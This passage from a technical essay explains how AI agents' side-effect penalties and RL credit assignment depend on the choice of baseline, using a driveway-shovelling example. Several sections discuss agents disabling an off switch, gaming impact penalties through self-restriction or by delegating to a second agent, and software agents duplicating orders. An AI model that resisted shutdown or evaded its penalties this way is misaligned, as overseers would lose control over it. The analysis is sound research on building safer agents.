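in a given state. If we ignore the labour and count only whether the driveway is clear, shovelling is better on average, at 0.98 against 0.80. Its harm rate is the share of afternoons on which shovelling spoils a driveway that the sun would have cleared, and the two averages allow any value from 0 to 0.02. To narrow that down, the owner has to find out how the same afternoon would have gone both ways.

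The choice of baseline thus depends mostly on what else is going on around the agent.

| Kind of task | Baseline | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes unless the agent changes it, as in an empty room | Starting state | Charges or credits the agent for any natural change |
| Things change by themselves and nobody reacts to the agent, as with melting snow | Inaction since the start | Can reward the agent for undoing its finished work |
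| A long job among people who respond to the agent | Stepwise inaction, with a forecast | Earlier actions drop out of the comparison |
| Continuous control, as in driving | A safe policy written by an expert | Takes time to write and fits only one kind of task |
| Random surroundings, with a simulator to hand | A distribution of inaction states | Costs a long simulation, and can hide harms that balance out |
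| Software that sends, pays or deletes | A milder action, fixed in advance | Somebody has to list the defaults and get them right |
| Deciding whether to have the agent at all | The agent never switched on | Depends on what people would have done instead |

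## Handling delayed effects and the undoing of finished work

Suppose the agent shovels the driveway on a cold afternoon and piles the snow on the slope above it. The next day the pile melts, water runs across the driveway, and by evening it has frozen. A stepwise inaction baseline doesn't penalize the agent for the ice, because it counts the later results of earlier actions as part of what will happen anyway. There was no ice while the agent was shovelling, and by the time the ice forms, skipping its last action would change nothing. The same is true if an agent drops a vase from a tall building. The vase is still whole when the agent lets go, and by the time it hits the ground, it would have broken whatever the agent had done a moment earlier.

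### Comparing two forecasts

The usual remedy is the *inaction rollout*, a forecast of what happens from a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. At every step, the designer runs one rollout from the state the agent just produced and another from the baseline state, and bases the penalty on the difference between them. For the dropped vase, the first forecast ends with a broken vase and the second with the vase still in the agent's hand, so the agent gets the penalty when it lets go.

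Turner and colleagues compared the two forecasts at a single later moment, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later moment, using a weighted average:

rollout value of s = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after the agent has been idle for k steps, V(sₖ) measures what the agent could still achieve from there, and γ is a discount factor. Lasting damage that begins after d steps counts for γᵈ of its full weight. If γ is 0.99, a vase that breaks after two steps counts for 0.98, but ice that forms after 500 steps counts for less than 0.01. So a designer who worries about slow damage needs a γ very close to 1 and a model that is reliable that far ahead.

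The forecast also has to start from the whole state, including anything already on its way. Software agents often get this wrong. For example, an agent places an order, gets no confirmation, finds no order in the account and places it again, and both orders go through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) found that one model, gpt-6-sol, produced such duplicates in 20 per cent of runs disrupted by a fault. Checking against the true current state lowered the rate only to 18 per cent, because that check can't detect requests still in transit. A check that could detect them lowered it to 12 per cent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a finding by Li that leading agents repeated a request in 56 to 74 per cent of runs in which the first was still in transit or had arrived twice.

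### The open door and the red light

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a perfect rollout leaves a gap. Suppose an agent has to go to the shop, so it opens the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Let the penalty for a broken vase be 1. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the sums are as follows.

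| Where the agent is | What it does | Forecast after that | Forecast if it does nothing instead | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | Opens the door | Vase breaks | Vase stays whole | 1 |
| Outside, door open | Walks on to the shop | Vase breaks | Vase breaks | 0 |
| Outside, door open | Closes the door | Vase stays whole | Vase breaks | 0, or 1 if gains count too |

An agent that walks on receives a total penalty of 1. Closing the door would save the vase, but the agent would receive the same penalty and take an extra step, so it leaves the door open. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, closing the door raises the total to 2.

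The inaction baseline compares the actual outcome with one where the agent never left home and the vase is still whole. A broken vase therefore counts against the agent for the rest of the run, which the agent can avoid by closing the door.

The same fault could kill someone when the agent is driving a car. Suppose the agent has to drive down a straight road, and once it has accelerated, the car keeps rolling at a constant speed. The light ahead is red and a pedestrian is crossing the road. When the agent accelerates, the rollout shows the car hitting the pedestrian, so the agent incurs the penalty then. From the next step on, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty, while braking departs far from the default and may add one. Under the inaction baseline, the car is still parked and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to brake.

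Tong and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline in 2025 because it penalizes an effect only once and never penalizes inaction. Those properties cause the problem here. The agent has already been penalized for the effect on the pedestrian, and driving on counts as inaction, so it brings no further penalty.

The counterfactual contribution avoids this because it can be negative or positive. It is the value forecast after an action minus the value forecast without it. Opening the door gets a credit of −1 and closing it gets +1. In a predictable world, the forecast without one action is the same as the forecast after the previous action, so the intermediate forecasts cancel when the credits are added. The total is the value of the final outcome minus the value of the outcome if the agent had never acted. But somebody has to decide that a whole vase is worth more than a broken one, and designers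 resort to side-effect penalties because nobody has listed everything worth protecting.

One compromise needs no such list. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty from 2022 that rises whenever the agent moves the world further from the inaction baseline and falls whenever the agent moves it back. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the distance between the final state and the baseline. The penalty falls when the agent closes the door, but unfortunately it also falls when the agent puts a rescued vase back on the belt to break.

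Rollouts have a further weakness, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with an agent that jumps. The forecast assumes that the agent does nothing after its current action, including preparing to land, so it predicts that every jump will end in a fall. They suggest forecasting with a different policy, such as the one the agent is following. That would also avoid penalizing an agent that opens the door but intends to close it. However, if the baseline forecast still assumes inaction, the agent could open the door without penalty and then decide to leave it open, because once the door is open, the baseline would again include a broken vase.

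### Undoing a means and undoing an end

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting. We want the agent to close the door, because it opened the door only to get to the shop, but not to put the vase back, because saving the vase was the goal. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to do either, while the inaction baseline can give it a reason to do both.

How long ago the change happened also matters. Naiff and Goel think short-term offsetting is often desirable, but reversing something done long ago can do severe harm because other people have made plans around it. If the owner has arranged a delivery because the driveway is clear, shovelling the snow back on is worse than never having cleared it.

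Language-model agents often fail to undo temporary changes, even when no penalty discourages them from doing so. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models with 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. In one task, a user wants less on-screen motion during a video-editing session, and the calendar shows that the session ends in two hours. Agents typically changed the setting for the whole phone and did nothing to change it back. Across ten models, agents had no plan to reverse the change in 64 per cent of clearly temporary requests. In a separate group of temporary changes across seven models, they failed to restore the user's earlier settings in 58 per cent of cases.

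These rates overstate how often ordinary requests go wrong, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. The models also date from early 2026 or before. But the tasks show that the wording of a request can help an agent tell a means from an end. Asking to turn off background sounds "while I read" implies that they should come back on afterward, whereas the same request without that phrase does not.

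Krakovna and colleagues propose leaving the distinction to the task reward. They would use the inaction baseline, which allows offsetting, and reward the agent in every state where the task is still done, rather than once when it finishes. On the cold afternoon, for example, the agent clears 12 inches of snow that would have stayed. If the penalty is 0.1 per step for each inch of deviation, the agent loses 1.2 per step while the snow is cleared.

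| How the owner rewards the agent | Each later step if the driveway stays clear | Each later step if the agent puts the snow back |
|---|---|---|
| 50, once, when the driveway is first clear | −1.2 | 0 |
| 1.5 for every step on which the driveway is clear | 0.3 | 0 |

Only the reward at every step gives the agent a reason to leave the driveway clear. The agent still has a reason to close the door, because it gets no reward for an open door.

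When such a reward isn't practical, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. After the agent has rescued the vase, the default is a vase standing safely off the belt, so putting it back counts as a deviation. No reward arrives between opening the door and leaving it open, so the agent is still compared with one that stayed at home. This works only if rewards are rare. If the designer adds small rewards for progress at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline, with all its faults. The designer also needs a rollout at each restart. Otherwise, the agent could set damage in motion just before a reward, and that damage would become part of the new baseline.

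### How far the objections reach

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding every state in which the task is done. One is that these states may have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them. On the driveway, the agent has a margin of 0.3 per step. If the only place to put the snow is against a neighbour's gate, and this adds a penalty of 0.2 per step, the agent will put it there. If it could use the verge instead, it would do so to avoid the penalty. The agent therefore still has a reason to avoid side effects, but when it has no cleaner way to do the job, it will accept those whose penalty is smaller than the margin.

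The margin is hard to set, however, because the designer has to know in advance how much penalty the task itself will incur. After 24 inches of snow, a clear driveway would incur a penalty of 2.4 per step, more than the reward of 1.5, so the agent would again gain by putting the snow back.

They also point out that many tasks have no distinct finished state, because the agent collects rewards along the way. This matters more for delivering parcels than for keeping a driveway clear all winter, where each clear hour can earn its own reward. An agent rewarded for each delivery could have an incentive to take a parcel back. To prevent that, the owner would have to keep rewarding the agent for every parcel that stays delivered.

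The remaining objection is that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its job has a reason to avoid being switched off. This seems the most serious of the three, because the incentive follows directly from the proposal and grows the longer the agent could keep running. Even without the new reward, the inaction baseline did not always stop agents from disabling an off switch. When Krakovna and colleagues tested it in Turner's off-switch world, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses. They left it alone if the penalty counted gains too, but such a penalty can also discourage useful changes.

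Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is unsolved and needs a new baseline. They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Everything downstream of the goal is a consequence of the task, and the agent should leave it alone. It may undo anything else. For example, a clear driveway lets the owner drive to work, so the agent should not interfere with the drive. The open door is upstream of reaching the shop, so the agent may close it. The graph captures this distinction well when it is available and the task has a definite goal. They leave open how to handle other tasks.

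### Keeping future tasks possible

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues also tries to explain why side effects matter in the first place. Their answer is that the owner may want something else done in the same place afterwards. If the agent breaks the vase today, nobody can ask it to put flowers in the vase tomorrow. They therefore give the agent an additional reward for how well it could perform an unknown future task, starting from wherever its current task leaves the world:

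r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the target from s, so it is near 1 for a target close by and 0 for one out of reach. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that, where 1 − γ is taken as the chance of the task ending at any given step. β is the weight on future tasks relative to the current one.

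On its own, this reward produces interference. Suppose the snow on the driveway will melt in one step unless the agent covers it with a tarpaulin. Some future tasks need snow, such as building a snowman, and others need a clear driveway. As long as the snow is there, both remain possible, because the agent can uncover it whenever it likes. Once the snow has melted, only the tasks that need a clear driveway remain. In a two-state example with the same structure, Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent gains by blocking the change if

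F(snow) > (1 − γ) · F(clear)

When γ is 0.99, the agent puts up the tarpaulin if more than about 1 per cent of future tasks need snow.

This led them to a formal definition of interference. Set the reward for the current task to zero, so that the agent has no legitimate reason to depart from the default. Let W(π) be the total additional reward, discounted over time, that the agent expects if it follows policy π from the start, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy π has

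W(π) > W(π′)

To remove the incentive, they add an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy from the start. When the future task begins, both agents head for its target, and the real agent is rewarded only when both have arrived. The value of the task becomes

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[ γ^max(N, N′) ]

where N is the number of steps the real agent needs from its state s, and N′ is the number the reference agent needs from s′. If the snow has melted on the default course, the reference agent can never build a snowman, so the real agent gains nothing by saving snow for one.

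In a deterministic world, where the same actions always have the same results, this is enough to rule out interference. The larger of N and N′ is never less than N′, so no task can be worth more than γ^N′. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets exactly γ^N′ for every task, and no other policy can do better.

The proof fails when chance is involved, because the two agents can have different luck. Suppose the snow melts with probability 0.80, and the calculation draws the weather separately for each agent. If the real agent does nothing, both have snow with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it puts up the tarpaulin, it is certain to have snow, so the probability that both do rises to 0.20. The agent again gains by interfering, provided it can shovel the driveway later if necessary. If both agents have the same weather, the probability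 is 0.20 either way and the gain disappears. Krakovna and colleagues suggest refining the definition in this way, but outside a simulator the refinement runs into the same difficulty as before.

They tested the method in five small grid worlds. Sushi is the restaurant with the conveyor belt. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In Box, the quickest path pushes a box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it somewhere the agent can still move it. The two coin worlds contain two or three coins with boxes in the way, and collecting a coin is irreversible. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and of side effects in the others. For comparison, one agent received a reward for being able to return to its starting state.

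| Additional reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
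| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return fails in Box and the coin worlds because the agent has to do something irreversible. It loses the whole reward when it does, so it has no reason to avoid further damage. The exact future-task method with a baseline made no mistakes in the four worlds it could handle. The neural network, which estimates the values instead of storing them all, was less reliable but still cut side effects in the largest world by about two thirds.

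The agents also needed less help than in the earlier experiments with penalties, because they learned what doing nothing leads to from their own experience rather than from a perfect model. The results were similar. But none of the five worlds contains an open door or anything like it, so the door example is an argument, rather than experimental evidence, for Krakovna and colleagues' recommendation to run the baseline from the start of the episode instead of step by step.

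*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that has to act before it learns what its designer wants, and derives a solution much like attainable utility preservation. Such an agent has good reason to keep many goals achievable, because any of them might turn out to be the right one.

### Blocking moves the robot would never make

These methods compare what an agent can do with what it could have done. An agent may be able to change that comparison without changing much else. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) looks for the cause of this problem. An agent is *time-inconsistent* if it would accept a loss now to restrict its own choices later.

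His example is a robot on a grid with two buttons. The robot earns r the first time it stands on the blue button. Its penalty is based on one auxiliary goal, which would pay p for standing on the red button. If the robot moves from n steps away from the red button to m steps away, the penalty is

p · |γⁿ − γᵐ|

The robot starts seven steps from the red button and eight from the blue one. The direct route to blue takes it within three steps of red and then back out to seven. A longer route to blue takes 46 steps. Armstrong then lets the robot block itself, without penalty, from moving south for more than 30 turns. The red button lies to the south, so the robot's best way to reach it would be to walk to the square three steps north of it, wait for the block to end, and go south. The totals here assume a block of 31 turns, γ = 0.8, r = 5 and p = 1.

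| What the robot does | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the direct route | rγ⁸ | 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) | 0.23 |
| Goes the long way round | rγ⁴⁶ | 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) | −0.42 |
| Blocks south, then takes the direct route | rγ⁸ | p(γ⁷ − γ³⁴) | 0.63 |

The robot incurs one penalty for putting the red button out of reach. After that, walking past the button doesn't change how soon the robot could reach it, so the rest of the walk adds no penalty. Because the robot was never going to move south, the restriction removes only options it would not have used, and its path is the same as before.

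A 31-turn block gives a lower penalty than walking past only if γ is below about 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the block's penalty is 0.22, compared with 0.076 for walking past. But the distances imply that 12 turns are enough to cover the walk, and a 12-turn block has a penalty of p(γ⁷ − γ¹⁵). For every γ between 0 and 1, this is less than the penalty for walking past, 2p(γ³ − γ⁷), though at γ = 0.99 the difference is tiny (0.072 against 0.076).

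Changing the baseline doesn't help. In both the starting-state and the inaction baseline, the robot is seven steps from the red button. At n steps from the button, the penalty is p · |γ⁷ − γⁿ|, so the robot benefits from making itself unable to reach the button in fewer than seven turns. Armstrong concludes that the deviation measure causes the problem. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so the agent can change the measure by changing which actions are available. A measure that depends only on facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, is an ordinary reward function and gives the agent no reason to do this.

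He cautions that one could keep "go south" in the robot's list of actions and instead describe a new state of the world in which going south does nothing. The agent is then consistent on paper, since its list of actions never changes, but it will still put itself in that state.

One commenter replied that it depends on who calculates the penalty. If someone outside the agent calculates it and assumes that the agent can still make every move, the agent gains nothing by restricting itself. But if the agent can tell that person what it has ruled out, it could announce that it will never do anything with more than the smallest possible penalty. If the person believed it, the penalty would no longer constrain the agent. The commenter also doubted that real agents have free actions of this kind outside the model their designer built. Another reader thought that self-restriction could sometimes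 be desirable, for instance if it leads an agent to acquire a narrow ability instead of a general one.

In practice, a designer should probably fix the list of possible actions before the run and not let the agent do the calculation. Chen's rule that a contract must fix every default in advance serves the same purpose. People whose pay depends on a baseline need similar rules, since they too can profit by shifting it.

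### Acting through a second agent

An agent can also affect the world through someone or something else. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong argues that this completely defeats a plain stepwise baseline. If an agent builds a second agent and then takes only the no-op, the actual and baseline states are identical at every later step, so the penalty is zero whatever the second agent does.

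The reply in the comments was that this is another delayed effect of the kind rollouts exist to catch. A forecast made when the first agent builds the second includes what the second will do, so the builder incurs a penalty at that point. Armstrong accepted that rollouts help, and that they in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline starting from that moment, but he doubted that they help enough. The designer has to set the penalty low enough for the agent to do some useful work, and building a second agent might incur a smaller penalty than doing the work directly.

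Whether a second agent weakens the penalty depends on what the penalty measures. With the inaction baseline and a measure based on facts about the world, a second agent makes no difference, because its effects count just as the first agent's would. Measures based on what the agent itself can achieve are weaker. According to Naiff and Goel's summary of Armstrong's results, a penalty for losing abilities still works, but a penalty for gaining them may not, because the new abilities belong to the second agent. Naiff and Goel regard the second agent as a symptom of a wider problem, since an agent could also persuade a person to act for it.

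The owner often wants the agent to ask someone else to act. If the agent phones the neighbour with the plough, it gets no credit for the clear driveway under the plain stepwise baseline, because it is idle by the time the plough arrives. With a rollout, the agent gets credit for the call, because the forecast changes from snowy to clear when the neighbour agrees to come.

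## Training an agent on the difference it makes

An agent will learn to phone the neighbour only if its training connects the call with a driveway that is clear hours later. *Policy-gradient* methods, a large family within reinforcement learning, make this connection crudely. After each run they make every action more likely in proportion to all the reward that came after it. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, the change to the policy is

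Σₜ Gₜ · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action *a* in state *s*, and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction in which to adjust the policy's settings to make that action more likely. Gₜ is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from step *t* onwards. If the driveway is clear at five, training makes everything the agent has done since noon more likely, including any time it spent standing in the garage. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes this as reasoning *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this".

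### Right on average, but slow

The method still gets the right answer eventually. Leaving aside the cost of shovelling for now, suppose the agent shovels on half of the mild afternoons. Every clear driveway pushes the policy by 10 towards whatever the agent did that day, and a snowy one doesn't push it at all. In a hundred afternoons, 49 driveways are clear after shovelling and 40 after waiting. The pushes add up to 490 towards shovelling and 400 towards waiting, a net 0.9 per afternoon in favour of shovelling.

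But the push on a single afternoon has a standard deviation of about 9.4, ten times its average, so the agent needs about 436 afternoons for the average push to be two standard errors from zero. Without the sun, the driveway would never clear by itself, and shovelling would clear it 18 times in a hundred. Shovelling would contribute the same amount as before, but the agent would need only 40 afternoons. With the sun, it needs the other 396 to average out reward that would have come anyway.

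The standard remedy is to subtract a number *b* from the return before using it. If *b* doesn't depend on the action, the average push stays the same, because

Σₐ π(a | s) · b · ∇log π(a | s) = b · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b · ∇1 = 0

Researchers in this field call *b* a baseline too.

### The usual baseline is the agent's own habit

The usual choice for *b* is V(s), the return the agent can expect from state *s* if it follows its current policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action *a* first and then follows its policy. The difference between them is the *advantage*:

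A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the driveway example, Q is 9.8 for shovelling and 8 for waiting. An agent that shovels half the time has a V of 8.9, so shovelling has an advantage of +0.9 and waiting −0.9. These advantages compare each action with what the agent usually does. If the baseline were inaction instead, shovelling would be worth +1.8 and waiting 0.

| How often the agent shovels | V | Advantage of shovelling | Advantage of waiting |
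|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.0 | +1.8 | 0 |
| Half the time | 8.9 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Nine times in ten | 9.62 | +0.18 | −1.62 |
| Always | 9.8 | 0 | −1.8 |

The advantage equals the comparison with inaction only for an agent that never shovels. This hardly matters for the policy update, because the gap between the two actions is 1.8 in every row. But the advantages in a training log are a misleading record of achievement, because the average advantage of an agent's own actions is always zero, whether the agent is diligent or idle.

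Subtracting V cuts the 436 afternoons to 44, and subtracting 8, the value of doing nothing, would cut them to 48. In this example, a designer who wants credits that people can read as contributions could therefore subtract the value of doing nothing and lose very little. But somebody would have to find out that value, whereas the agent's ordinary runs already provide an estimate of V.

Once we subtract a penalty for shovelling, Q for shovelling falls to 7.8, V becomes 7.9, and the advantages are −0.1 for shovelling and +0.1 for waiting. The same training now teaches the agent to wait indoors, as it should.

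### Working backwards from the outcome

Subtracting V removes the sun's average effect, but not its effect on a particular day. An agent that shovels still gets 10 − 8.9 = 1.1 on an afternoon when the sun would have cleared all the snow anyway. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind and ETH Zürich tried to improve on this by using what the agent learns after it acts.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reversed the question. They asked how likely it was that the agent had taken a given action, considering what happened later. Apart from any reward that arrives immediately, they showed that the advantage equals

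A(s, a) = E[ Σₖ ( h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s) − 1 ) · γᵏ · Rₖ ]

where Rₖ is the reward *k* steps later, γ is the discount factor, and h(a | s, sₖ) is the probability that the agent took action *a* in state *s*, given that it reached state sₖ after *k* steps.

If the agent shovels half the time, a clear driveway raises the probability that it shovelled from 0.50 to 0.55. The ratio is 1.10, so shovelling earns about 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 for each clear driveway. Averaged over all afternoons, including the snowy ones, that comes to 0.9, the same advantage as before. If the snow was certain to melt, a clear driveway is no evidence of what the agent did, so the probability stays at 0.50, the ratio is 1, and the reward adds nothing to the sum. Another advantage is that each outcome updates every action, so an agent that waited also learns something about shovelling.

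Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea on small problems, with 100 runs of each. In one, the agent's first choice led to a final reward of +1 or −1, after a few steps that added random rewards with a standard deviation of up to 2. The method performed better under this noise than an ordinary policy gradient. A variant that assigned credit using the total return rather than the later state did about as well as the ordinary method, because it also had to model the noise.

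A problem arises when the later state reveals the action. A heap of snow on the verge shows that the agent shovelled, so *h* rises to 1 and the ratio to 2. Shovelling then gets credit for the full 10, even on afternoons when the sun was enough. The heap was useful for deciding whether the agent was an actual cause of the clear driveway, but here it brings back all the noise. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) proved in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that hindsight credit assignment reduces to REINFORCE if every sequence of actions leads to a different state. They argue that real states usually contain such traces, because a state detailed enough to act on is also detailed enough to reveal what the agent did.

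They proposed to look back from the reward instead. Their *contribution coefficient* is

w(s, a, u) = p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

where *u* is a rewarding outcome, such as "the driveway is clear", and p(a | s, u) is the probability that the agent took action *a*, given that outcome. The heap no longer matters, and shovelling earns 0.10 × 10 for a clear driveway with or without one.

In the main experiment, the agent can pick up a key at the first step of a track. It then collects apples of varying value, and a hundred steps later it needs the key to reach a treasure. With exact coefficients, contribution analysis solved the task almost at once and did as well as a method that knew the true value of every action. Hindsight credit assignment did barely better than REINFORCE. The states recorded whether the agent was carrying the key, so hindsight credit assignment gave the key credit for the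 apples. When neural networks had to learn the coefficients, contribution analysis still needed fewer episodes than the other methods, over 30 runs of each.

Exact coefficients are hard to learn, however. On the driveway, a learner that looks only at clear driveways needs about 435 afternoons to tell 0.55 from 0.50 with the same confidence as before, which is no better than plain REINFORCE. The method helps on longer jobs with many unrelated rewards, where a coefficient of zero lets the learner ignore the apples. Even there, the model can learn only from runs of the current policy, and if the model is wrong, the credit is biased. When Meulemans and colleagues made the treasure worth the same as one kind of apple, the version that identified outcomes by the size of the reward did noticeably worse, while a version that had learned to recognise the rewarding objects continued to do well.

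### Telling skill from luck

Contribution analysis gives shovelling the same credit for every clear driveway, whatever the weather. Mesnard and colleagues had tried to account for such outside factors two years earlier. In their example, Alice plays football with strangers and wins despite playing badly, because her partner Megan is very good. An ordinary policy gradient makes all of Alice's mistakes more likely. If the baseline accounts for how good Megan turned out to be, it already predicts the win, so Alice's play gets almost no credit.

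In their method, *counterfactual credit assignment*, the number that multiplies ∇log π(a | s) is

Gₜ − V(sₜ, Φₜ)

where Φₜ is information that becomes available only later. On the driveway, Φ could be a thermometer reading that shows whether the sun was enough. If it was, V is 10 and the difference is 0 whatever the agent did. If only shovelling would have cleared the driveway, V is 5 for an agent that shovels half the time, so the difference is +5 for shovelling and −5 for waiting. With perfect readings, the agent needs only about 18 afternoons instead of 44.

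Φ must not contain any information about the action that the state doesn't already provide. A thermometer reading meets this condition, but a puddle on the driveway doesn't, because melting snow leaves a puddle only if nobody has shovelled the snow away. If Φ reveals the action completely, V(s, Φ) predicts the result of that action, the difference averages zero, and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent treats everything as luck.

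They trained one neural network to extract Φ from the whole run so that Φ would help predict the return. They trained a second network to predict the action from Φ, and penalized the first to the extent that these predictions improved on the policy's own probabilities.

In the hardest version of the key-and-door task, the door gave a reward of 1 and each of ten apples gave either 1 or 10 at random. A standard learner needed around three billion steps to reach an 80 per cent chance of opening the door, while counterfactual credit assignment solved the task quickly and consistently. In another test, episodes mixed several small tasks, some with much smaller rewards than others. Counterfactual credit assignment solved all of them within 500 million steps, while the standard learner still couldn't solve the low-reward ones after two billion.

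The second network is also the method's weak point. In a simple choice task with almost no randomness, the method did worse than an ordinary policy gradient because Φ still contained some information about the action, so the agent attributed some of its own results to luck. Weakening the penalty made this much worse.

Li and colleagues replay the run with a baseline policy choosing some of the actions, so they don't have to guess at the luck. They then divide the change in the return among the actions by Shapley value. They proved that every baseline policy gives the same policy gradient on average, but the baseline still determines what the credits mean. In a small puzzle, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. When the baseline moved at random, nearly every step earned similar credit. The steps after the door earned almost none when the baseline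 could already find its way but ignored walls.

In their most telling test, each episode had 100 steps, every step added noise with a standard deviation of 10, and only the first action affected the final reward, by 1 on average. Their method found the right policy in all of 1,000 runs. REINFORCE found it in about 58 per cent, and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, in about 5 per cent. The advantage can disappear without noise, and in a separate two-branch task without noise, several older methods did as well or better.

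This requires a simulator that someone can reset to an earlier moment, and at least one extra run for every real one. The algorithm also redraws chance events as soon as the replay departs from the recorded run. In the driveway example, replaying the afternoon without the shovelling would redraw the weather, unless the designer had included the weather in the simulator's state at noon.

The table gives the credit for shovelling when the driveway is clear and the agent shovels half the time.

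| How the learner assigns credit | If the sun was enough | If only shovelling would do |
|---|---|---|
| All later reward (REINFORCE) | 10 | 10 |
| Later reward minus the agent's average | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Contribution coefficient times reward | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later reward minus the agent's average in that weather | 0 | 5 |
| Replay in the same weather without shovelling | 0 | 10 |

### When every attempt passes

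Developers of language models often use a simpler baseline. In *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which dates from 2024, the model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and attempt *i* receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The baseline is again the agent's usual performance, this time on one task. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, and the usual implementations set every advantage to zero.

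Groups in which every attempt gets the same score are common. If each attempt passes independently with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts gives no signal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes. For groups of eight, with the weather drawn afresh for each attempt, this probability is 39 per cent when the driveway agent shovels half the time and 85 per cent when it always shovels. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that the share of groups with equal scores tended to rise while agents were being trained to operate phone screens. In those groups, the model was updated only by a term that keeps it close to an earlier version of itself.

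Attempts at a software task usually start from identical copies, so eight attempts at the same afternoon are a closer comparison. On the 80 afternoons when the sun is enough, all eight pass. Perhaps four shovelled for nothing and four stayed indoors, but all eight get an advantage of zero, so the agent does not learn to avoid needless shovelling. On the 18 afternoons when only shovelling works, the four that shovelled pass and the others fail, so the agent learns only from groups in which shovelling was rewarded.

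The formula also gives the most weight to rare outcomes. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail scores, each success has an advantage of √(failures / successes). If seven attempts pass and one fails, each success gets 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. If an agent has almost stopped waiting, training therefore strongly discourages waiting whenever it fails, but doesn't encourage it when waiting would have been enough.

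Most of the remedies that *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys are meant to avoid wasting computation. DAPO replaces equal-score groups with fresh ones, and GRESO predicts which tasks will produce equal-score groups and skips those tasks. That is sensible if the aim is to pass more tests. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models did worse the larger the share of tasks on which every attempt failed, with a correlation of −0.86. But discarding the tasks that every attempt passes also discards those on which the agent could have done less. RL-ZVP keeps these groups and builds a signal from how uncertain the model was about each word or word fragment, which is not directly related to whether an action was needed.

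A more direct fix is to penalise the work. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) points out that GRPO accepts any numerical reward and learns wherever that reward varies within a group. If shovelling subtracts 2 from the reward, attempts on a sunny afternoon score 8 with shovelling and 10 without, so GRPO can now favour waiting. But dividing by the standard deviation then causes another problem. In the table, half of each group shovels.

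| Kind of afternoon | Out of 100 | Reward for shovelling | Reward for waiting | Shovelling minus the group mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sun is enough | 80 | 8 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Only shovelling works | 18 | 8 | 0 | +4 | +1 |
| Too much snow | 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average over all 100 | | | | −0.10 | −0.64 |

Before the division, the average is −0.10, exactly the advantage of shovelling after subtracting the labour. The division makes saving 2 units of labour count as much as losing a driveway worth 10. If shovelling took only 0.5 units of labour, it would be well worth doing. The average would be +0.65 before the division but still −0.64 after it, so the agent would learn not to shovel. A designer who adds a penalty to teach restraint should therefore subtract the group mean without dividing. Otherwise even a tiny penalty can teach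 the agent to neglect jobs that need its work.

### Crediting single steps and tool calls

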